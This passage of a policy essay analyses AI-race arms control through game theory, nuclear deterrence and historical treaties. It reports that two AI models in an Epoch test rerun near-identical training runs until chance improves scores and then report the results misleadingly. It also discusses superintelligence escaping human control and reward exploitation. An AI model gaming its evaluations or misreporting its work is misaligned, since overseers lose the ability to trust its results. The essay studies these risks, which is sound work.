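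Gray's explanation also does not easily explain why rivals limit some weapons and not others. Between 1969 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and to ban biological weapons, but they did not limit MIRVs, although relations between them were the same in all three cases. Gray could answer that the two agreements were unimportant, but then any agreement that rivals reach would count as proof that they did not need it. A fair test requires a measure of an agreement's importance that does not depend on whether rivals reached it.

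### Shallow treaties and easy music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) propose such a measure in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement hardly matters.

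They compare this conclusion to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. Orchestras in her district now rehearse 75 per cent less. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in one that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes in each, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply with their treaties because they choose ones that require little of them.

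In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, deeper treaties are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating as the agreed cuts grow. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The American and Soviet record on nuclear weapons offers some support. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. According to Downs and colleagues, the SALT II treaty of 1979 let the number of land-based missiles with MIRVs grow by 40 per cent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and its members broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers each displaced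 nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The nuclear treaties at the end of the Cold War cut arsenals deeply, but Downs and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from this, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing.

The best statistical reply concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who matched members with non-members that seemed equally likely to join. They estimated that a country had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 per cent chance inside it. If the matching worked, the treaty restrained states that would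 otherwise have pursued these weapons.

Governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons, so the matched countries may still have differed in whether they wanted them. CSIS notes that some members never wanted the bomb, while others wanted it and joined under pressure. In other member states, new leaders may regret their predecessors' decision to join but find it hard to leave, because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. A treaty that seemed to require little restraint when a country signed it can therefore become a real constraint after a change of government.

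A more basic reply is that Downs and colleagues assume something close to a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that their argument fails if such situations are rare. In an assurance game, each government prefers joint restraint to having the weapon alone, but both build it if they distrust each other. A treaty that gives them enough trust to hold back is deep, because it changes what both do, yet neither is tempted to cheat. Compliance would therefore be high and enforcement light, just as with a treaty that changed nothing.

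Antarctica comes closest to this. By freezing territorial claims, the treaty removed a reason to compete, and its members have largely kept it.

The Biological Weapons Convention fits the original argument better. It required little change from the United States, which had already given up the weapons, but a lot from the Soviet Union, which was expanding its programme. The treaty had no inspectors and no agreed punishment for violations, and the Soviet Union cheated.

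### Military value, horror and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth identify causes of restraint other than a low opinion of the weapon. They compared attempts at arms control, from ancient bans on poison to the recent treaty on cluster munitions, to find what distinguished the successes from the failures. They found that success depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its horror, and that a ban also has to be feasible. Feasibility depends on whether there is a clear line between what the ban allows and what it forbids, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can check one another's compliance, and how many states have to agree.

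Chemical weapons show that military value alone does not determine whether states use a weapon. Gas is useful because it forces an enemy to fight in protective gear, yet most states have avoided using it in war. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to the suffering gas causes and the fear of retaliation in kind. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the states that have them will not give them up because nothing else is as effective.

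The feasibility of a limit explains some failures that a weapon's military value and the horror it inspires do not. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict submarine attacks and aerial bombing to certain targets, but the rules collapsed in wartime, when commanders found them impractical. Complete bans on a weapon have generally done better. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules and still worked for a time, but they involved only two parties and applied in peacetime.

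Studying failures as well as successes makes this approach more informative than a list of treaties that lasted. It is still vulnerable to hindsight, because a weapon can look useless partly because armies never used it. The results also depend on what counts as success. Scharre and Lamberth place the ban on biological weapons among the most successful agreements, while accepting that some states violated it, as the Soviet Union did.

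### Inspection that exposes the inspected

Even rivals who both want limits may be unable to check them safely. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that because arms races are expensive, some agreement should usually leave both sides better off, and that states could address fears of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They argue that states refuse because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to reassure the inspecting side without making the inspected side too vulnerable.

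A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state considering cheating has a chance *q* of completing its weapon in a given period. If it does not succeed, inspectors have a chance *t* of catching it. Let *V* be what the agreement saves the two sides by avoiding conflict, *W* what the cheater would gain by completing the weapon, and *c* the cost of trying. Leaving aside the discount for later payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating if:

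[*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)]*V* ≥ *qW* − *c*

The left side is the chance of detecting the cheating multiplied by what the cheater could lose, and the right side is the expected gain. When *V* is 10, *W* is 30 and *c* is 1, inspectors need at least an 11 per cent chance of catching an attempt that has a 10 per cent chance of completing the weapon. If a faster weapon doubles the chance of completion to 20 per cent, they need a chance of almost 38 per cent. If any inspection with more than a 30 per cent chance of success would reveal enough to make an attack tempting, the two sides can limit the slower weapon but not the faster one, even though both would prefer an agreement to conflict.

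Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three rivalries that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. The powers could not agree to limit armies or air forces, which could draw on conscripts and civilian factories. Checking such limits would have required intrusive inspection, and British ministers feared this would expose how poorly equipped their own forces were.

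Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The most contentious sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that concealed weapons work and protected him. He had some reason to fear for his safety, since the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams.

The clearest evidence comes from the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also concluded that inspection would embarrass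 its military more than weaken it. The better inspection method and the new view of inspection's risks together made the agreement possible.

Coe and Vaynman rely on officials' stated fears, which could be pretexts. Demands for inspection can also be pretexts, as in the 1970 MIRV talks, when safer inspections would probably not have changed Nixon's wish to keep the American lead.

The model correctly implies that Moscow would be tempted to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but it does not explain why Washington signed anyway. American officials believed they did not need to match a Soviet arsenal, so they could do without the assurance of compliance that the model assumes each government wants.

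Domestic politics may matter too. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

### The four cases compared

The table gives American judgements, because the evidence about what Soviet leaders believed is much thinner.

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Missile defence, 1966–72 | MIRVs, 1969–70 | Antarctica, 1958–59 |
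|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from sole possession, as judged then | Little against the Soviet Union, some against an unprepared poor country | Disputed: small once Moscow responded, or large with future technology | Real, at least for several years | Little from bases, though officials preferred Western control |
| Loss from the rival's sole possession, as judged then | Almost none that matching would prevent | Small for McNamara, larger for supporters of the system | Large | Possibly large in the long run |
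| Available substitute | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear retaliation | More missiles, which Washington had no plans to build | Research stations, which the treaty allowed |
| Amount already deployed | A limited stock | Soviet interceptors around Moscow, no working American system | None in 1969 | Research stations but no military bases |
| Domestic support | Weak, mainly the Joint Chiefs | Senate evenly split | Strong in the Pentagon, with doubts in Congress | Joint Chiefs wanted a claim, Eisenhower a shared regime |
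| Means of verification | Almost none | Satellites and other national intelligence | Flight tests visible, warheads inside missiles hidden | Inspection anywhere at any time |
| Outcome | American renunciation, then a treaty that Moscow broke | Strict limits from 1972 until the American withdrawal in 2002 | No ban, and both sides deployed them | Treaty still in force |

MIRVs were the only case in which the officials in charge clearly expected to gain from sole possession, and the only one in which the two governments failed to agree on restraint. That fits the idea that beliefs about sole possession matter. But MIRVs also had the strongest backing in the Pentagon, and four cases are too few to separate the two explanations. They are hard to separate anyway, because armed services support weapons they think are useful, and supporting a weapon for years also leads them to think well of it.

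The comparison can still rule out some simpler explanations. A treaty did not require good verification, since the Biological Weapons Convention had almost none. A weapon being new was not enough to produce a treaty either, since neither side had deployed a MIRV when Gerard Smith proposed his freeze.

A bigger problem is that three of the four cases are well known because some form of restraint followed. Testing whether a low opinion of a weapon is enough to stop a government from building it would require a list of weapons that officials thought worthless, including those that were built anyway. The Soviet biological programme belongs on that list, since some officials thought it redundant, but nobody knows how many others do. States have also mostly refrained from using chemical weapons despite their value. The belief is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint, and it is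 impossible to tell from these four cases how often it causes restraint.

Records of individual decisions are better evidence than the pattern across cases. The strongest evidence that beliefs mattered comes from the American review of 1969. The same officials, under the same public pressure, gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones, which they thought worth matching.

The belief had less effect on the Antarctic and ABM treaties. It made Antarctic bases easy to give up, but the West gave up on controlling the continent because it could not achieve that control. If the belief helped bring about the ABM Treaty, it did so mainly through senators and others, since Laird and Packard did not share it.

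### The balloon declaration of 1899

An older agreement shows clearly what happens when a ban comes up for renewal after the weapon has improved, which none of the four cases does. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons were then hard to steer and could carry little. The American delegate William Crozier argued against a permanent ban because more accurate balloons might one day be useful in battle.

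By the second Hague conference, in 1907, engineers had built steerable airships and the first aeroplanes. Delegates renewed the declaration to last until a third conference, which never met. Britain and the United States accepted it, but Germany and France did not, so it did not bind the main powers when they went to war in 1914. Scharre and Lamberth add that the delegates of 1899 had not foreseen how hard it would be to defend against attack from the air.

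The declaration suggests that restraint based on a weapon's present defects may last only until those defects are fixed. Relations between the European powers had also worsened by 1907, so Gray could attribute the failure to that rather than to aircraft. But the 1899 conference also banned expanding bullets, which did not offer armies a comparable new advantage, and many states still observe that ban.

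## The argument that a lead in advanced AI would be decisive

AI already has large economic, scientific and military uses, so no government could plausibly dismiss it the way Nixon's advisers could dismiss biological weapons, as nearly useless to a country with nuclear weapons. Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, writes about 80 per cent of the company's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. They also describe a test in which a model that anyone can download built working attacks on a popular web browser.

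Rivals could accept all this and still doubt that leading in AI would let one country dominate the others. McNamara had similar doubts about missile defence because he expected the Soviet Union to offset it. The obstacle to restraint on AI is the belief that the leader would gain so much, so quickly, that rivals could not respond.

### Four premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this belief its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a lead in technology and other resources that was large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Applied to rival states, the argument has four premises:

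1. AI speeds up research on AI.
2. A small lead therefore grows.
3. The leader can convert its lead into power over a rival that has nuclear weapons.
4. It can do so before the rival has time to respond.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out a recent version of this argument. Once one group automates AI research, each improvement helps to produce the next, and chips and algorithms could both still improve by many orders of magnitude. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. It might also invent what the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, calls a "wonder weapon", which could override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but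 accept that very rapid progress could give one state a decisive advantage.

A lead can grow in the sense of the second premise even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and each improves its AI by one step a month until the AI is good enough to double the pace. The leader is six steps ahead when it reaches that point. By the time the follower reaches it six months later, the leader has taken twelve more steps. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap has grown from six steps to twelve, and it will keep growing if later improvements raise the pace again. This assumes that the follower cannot copy or sabotage the leader's work.

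### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI could speed up research by helping people or by doing the research itself. The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training an AI, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

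On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older techniques. But its method made training slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared results after similar training times. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and reported the results misleadingly. Newer models that already knew the human method still could not match it, which suggests that they have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

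*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies. In each, the researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper and six days to answer it. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a whole company in which people and AI work together. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95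 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent.

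If the estimate is about right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each supplies half of it, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total while growth in computing power stays the same. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the rate of discovery, because the rate rises with the square root of labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra's rough estimate of the required gain in labour productivity is tenfold. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelvefold.

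These findings are compatible with Epoch's, because a model that cannot carry out a good research project by itself can still write the code and run the experiments for people who can. The company also had newer models than the two that Epoch tested without prior knowledge of the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* at the end of November that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

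The first premise is therefore probably true of at least one company, but that does not mean progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The recent evidence made him much more confident in the first link. It changed his view of the second less, because extra labour may achieve little without more computing power to test ideas. A doubling of progress rules out the most severe version of this bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still appear later.

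Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Less than three months earlier, the speed-up that METR's figures imply had less than a 4 per cent chance even under their most aggressive model. They could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong, which is a reason to be careful with the new dates too.

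### What a nuclear arsenal still protects

A lead in AI research becomes a decisive advantage only if it overcomes the rival's nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. McNamara's planners called this assured destruction. LawAI argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence remains intact, and that if AI undermines deterrence, the race endangers everyone, whoever wins it.

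*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could undermine deterrence. Pimpale, a policy researcher, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, because an attacker has to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, hit silos before their missiles launch, and stop any missiles that survive. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, first for the country in the lead.

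Pimpale applies this to the cost comparison that McNamara used against missile defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defence. But that would be a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut he forecasts would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile.

Even a tenfold cut in costs may be hard to reach. Pimpale cites the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require AI to remove most of the cost of production, which includes materials, components and physical labour as well as engineering.

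Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Pimpale describes satellites that could detect a moving submarine's wake by radar, or use lasers in clear weather to detect even a stationary submarine. Neither method would track a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need autonomous underwater drones. The same radar satellites could look for mobile launchers on land. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. But most of the systems Pimpale describes do not exist yet. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation in 2028.

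*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that missile defences might only have to stop the warheads that survive a first strike, as Soviet officials feared with Reagan's programme. This makes the attacker's task easier, but it is still hard. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, the first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the 30 that remain. The chance that none gets through is about 4 per cent. If both figures rise to 95 per cent, that chance is still only about 46 per cent. The attacker would also have to trust those figures without ever having tested the whole system in a war.

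A threatened state could also build more missiles, deliver warheads by coastal torpedo or stealth bomber, or smuggle them into the attacker's country in advance. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to modernise and enlarge their arsenals, though for reasons that go beyond AI. The political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he concludes that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, though it could spread weapons of mass destruction to more people.

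*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable a successful first strike would have to be before a government tried one:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of attempting it. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize has to be worth 102 if the chance of success is 50 per cent, about 12 if it is 90 per cent, and only 2 if it is 99 per cent. An AI lead could therefore weaken deterrence well before it made a first strike certain to work. The paper contrasts this with a race for human-level AI, where it assumes that the loser cannot strike back because the winner dominates in every domain. That assumption is the third premise, and it would fail if the loser's warheads survived, because the loser could still inflict *D*.

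A government with a large enough advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain a dominant AI system. Those considerations might still restrain a government that controlled such a system. Pimpale thinks the humanitarian objection is weakening because accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

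### Cyber operations and economic growth

AI's military value is easiest to see in cyber operations. In Epoch's browser test, GLM 5.3, a model with published weights (the numbers that determine how it works), attacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. This ability could help a state steal secrets or disrupt an enemy's industry.

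It is much less clear that advanced AI could disable a nuclear arsenal. A browser is open to the internet and its code is public, whereas armed forces try to isolate the systems that launch missiles. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright but might confuse or delay them. The attacker would also have to keep any access secret until it struck, without knowing whether the rival had repaired the flaw it relied on or had another way to send the launch order.

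Cyber capability also spreads quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model with published weights now scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months ago. A leader would have to turn its advantage into something more lasting within that time.

Economic growth could give the leader power without a war. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions have to be procured and produced, and that organisations have to learn to use them.

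Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI raises one country's growth to 20 per cent a year while the other grows at 4 per cent. The first economy would be about twice the size of the second after five years and four times its size after ten. The first country could afford much larger armed forces and attract allies that would otherwise stay neutral. But this would take years and be visible, so the rival would have time to copy the technology or enlarge its arsenal. Only much faster growth would satisfy the fourth premise.

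A secure nuclear arsenal deters invasion and nuclear attack, but it does not stop a rival from winning export markets, gaining influence over other countries or stealing secrets. A state could lose a great deal in these ways without having good reason to use nuclear weapons. The third premise is therefore doubtful if it means that the leading state could dictate terms to a nuclear power, but it is probably true if it means only that a lead would bring important advantages over one. American and Chinese leaders could reject the idea of a decisive advantage and still think that sole possession was worth having.

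### Why the belief can drive a race even if it is false

A government may decide not to hold back even if it is not convinced that a lead would be decisive. Suppose it gives each of the four premises a 60 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then only 13 per cent, but the stakes may be high enough for that to determine its policy.

In the assurance game from the first section, joint restraint is worth 3 to the government, sole possession 2, joint pursuit 1 and the rival's sole possession 0. Those payoffs apply if a lead is not decisive. If a lead is decisive, we assume that sole possession is worth 10 and the rival's sole possession −50. The other two payoffs stay the same, since we also assume that neither side gets a decisive lead when both pursue the technology. The table shows how confident the government must be in its rival's restraint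 for holding back to be the better choice.

| Chance that a lead is decisive | Gain from sole possession | Loss from the rival's sole possession | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2% | −0.84 | 2 | 70% |
| 5% | −0.6 | 3.5 | 85% |
| 10% | −0.2 | 6 | 97% |
| 15% | 0.2 | 8.5 | No amount is enough |

The gain becomes positive once the chance exceeds 12.5 per cent. Above that point the government is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it still thinks a lead would probably not be decisive.

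This depends on the government wanting to dominate its rivals. If it valued sole possession at 2 in either case, the gain would always be −1. At a 10 per cent chance, it would need to be 86 per cent sure that its rival would comply. That is a demanding standard, but good verification might meet it. A government that mainly fears losing could therefore accept an agreement that one hoping to win would refuse. Pimpale adds that the leading country has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the country behind it. Nixon and Kissinger took much the same view of a ban on MIRVs while the United States was ahead.

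A government that rejects the argument still has to consider whether its rival believes it. A rival that expects a lead to be decisive is less likely to hold back, so even a sceptical government may decide to keep up. It may also struggle to judge the rival's progress. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

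False beliefs could also make nuclear crises more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that the impression that a rival can locate one's nuclear forces may be enough to undermine deterrence. A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has reason to launch them sooner. Rendall and colleagues also consider whether a state might attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeded. They see reasons to doubt it, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would be reluctant to attack a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But they think a state might take the risk if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

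In the table, a decisive lead is worth 10 to the government that wins it. This assumes the government could control the AI.

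## The argument that the winner could not control advanced AI

A government has little reason to want the world's most powerful AI if it cannot control that AI. Opponents of an AI race argue that whoever first builds superintelligence may lose control of it, so that nobody could correct it or switch it off. If they are right, being the only country with superintelligence could be worse than living in a world without it. Nixon similarly warned that biological weapons could backfire by starting a global epidemic.

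Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but Rendall and colleagues explain why this may not be enough. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals could also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system might behave differently once deployed. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not shut down, so it could do harm without being hostile. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project.

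### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. For the sake of argument, it accepts their assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. It then argues that these assumptions make the race extremely dangerous for the winner.

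A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. Losing control is also more likely if AI can give one country a decisive advantage. Such an advantage probably requires a very rapid leap, because rivals could keep up or intervene in time if AI improved gradually. A rapid leap would leave researchers little time to find new ways of controlling AI, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on a far more capable one. The race would also draw money and people away from research on control.

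Katzke and Futerman claim that the risk of losing control is much higher if superintelligence would be decisive than if it would not, but they do not estimate that risk. They describe two other ways a race could harm the country in the lead. A rival might attack before the project was complete, and the few people in charge of a superintelligence could use it to seize power at home. The second danger would remain even if the AI did exactly what its operators told it to.

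Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the risk of losing control as an argument for racing. In 2024 he wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could give up part of it, if necessary, to get safety right. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a lead could last. They think China would refrain from attacking only if it believed it had a good chance of winning the race, and in a race that close the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Their reply depends on China being willing to attack a nuclear power, which Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt. If China would not attack, the United States might have time for safety work, but its leaders would still have to choose to use the time that way.

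The argument has less force against a government that wants better AI than its rival has but does not want superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Stopping short of superintelligence could be hard, however, if AI does much of the research and nobody knows how large the next improvement will be.

### Earlier models of a careless race

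The idea that competition makes AI more dangerous is older. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

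The teams' enmity *e* runs from 0, if they do not mind who wins, to 1, if another team's success is as bad as a disaster. When *n* teams know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own, each chooses:

*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ at 1, two bitter enemies choose a safety level of one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and their enmity falls to one-half, both choose complete safety. When two bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival reduces safety to stay ahead.

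Every team in this model has to compete, and somebody always builds the AI. The model therefore explains why competitors might neglect safety, but we cannot use it to find out whether they would prefer that nobody built the AI. Katzke and Futerman add that possibility.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each of two countries a choice between normal and accelerated development. One of them is still certain to succeed. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c* from the added danger. Coming first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, and a country that develops at the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

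(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If coming first is worth 20 more than coming second, and the slower country has a 30 per cent chance of coming first, the left side is 4. Each country will accelerate if the shared loss is below 4. Above 4, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

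### How much danger would justify restraint

Suppose a government values joint restraint at 0, winning with the AI under control at 10, and losing control of it at −100. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, where *q* is the chance of losing control. This is positive only when *q* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. At any higher risk, the government would prefer that nobody had superintelligence, even if it were sure of getting there first.

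The decision is different if the rival is already racing. Suppose the rival's victory is worth −10 to the other government, and a loss of control harms both countries equally, whoever causes it. Each country is equally likely to win if both race, and the risk of losing control is the same whether one races or both do. A government that stays out still faces that risk, and if the AI remains under control, the rival is certain to win. Joining gives the government an even chance of winning in that case and adds no risk, so joining is better unless disaster is certain.

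The table gives the expected payoffs, and how confident the government has to be in its rival's restraint before it holds back.

| Chance of losing control | Both restrain | I alone race | Rival alone races | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −5 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −19 | −10 | 90% |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −28 | −20 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | −45 | −55 | −50 | 10% |

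Once the danger exceeds 1 in 11 (about 9 per cent), the two governments are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They may still race, because at a 10 per cent danger a government needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back to do so itself.

A second competitor might also increase the danger, since both would have reason to cut corners. If the danger is 10 per cent when the rival races alone, staying out is worth −19. Joining is worth −100 multiplied by the new level of danger, so staying out is better only if joining would raise the danger above 19 per cent. That could happen if either country's AI could cause the disaster, whichever came first. Two independent programmes, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, have a 19 per cent chance of at least one disaster, which is the break-even point. If each programme were riskier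 than that, staying out would be best whatever the rival did.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with more favourable payoffs: 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a government does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11 per cent. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still make an agreement work. But the threshold is low because they assume that even a winner would be much worse off than under joint restraint. How much worse off depends partly on the chance of losing control, which they do not estimate.

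Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop a government from building superintelligence. In another of their examples, an American government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent to change that decision.

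*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives the general rule for racing against a rival that is holding back. If losing control is *k* times as bad as winning is good, racing is no longer worthwhile when the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 10 per cent when *k* is 9 and 1 per cent when *k* is 99. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing, who had written that deterrence could not work for AI unless the chance of disaster was well above 50 per cent. Under the essay's rule, the threshold reaches 50 per cent only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

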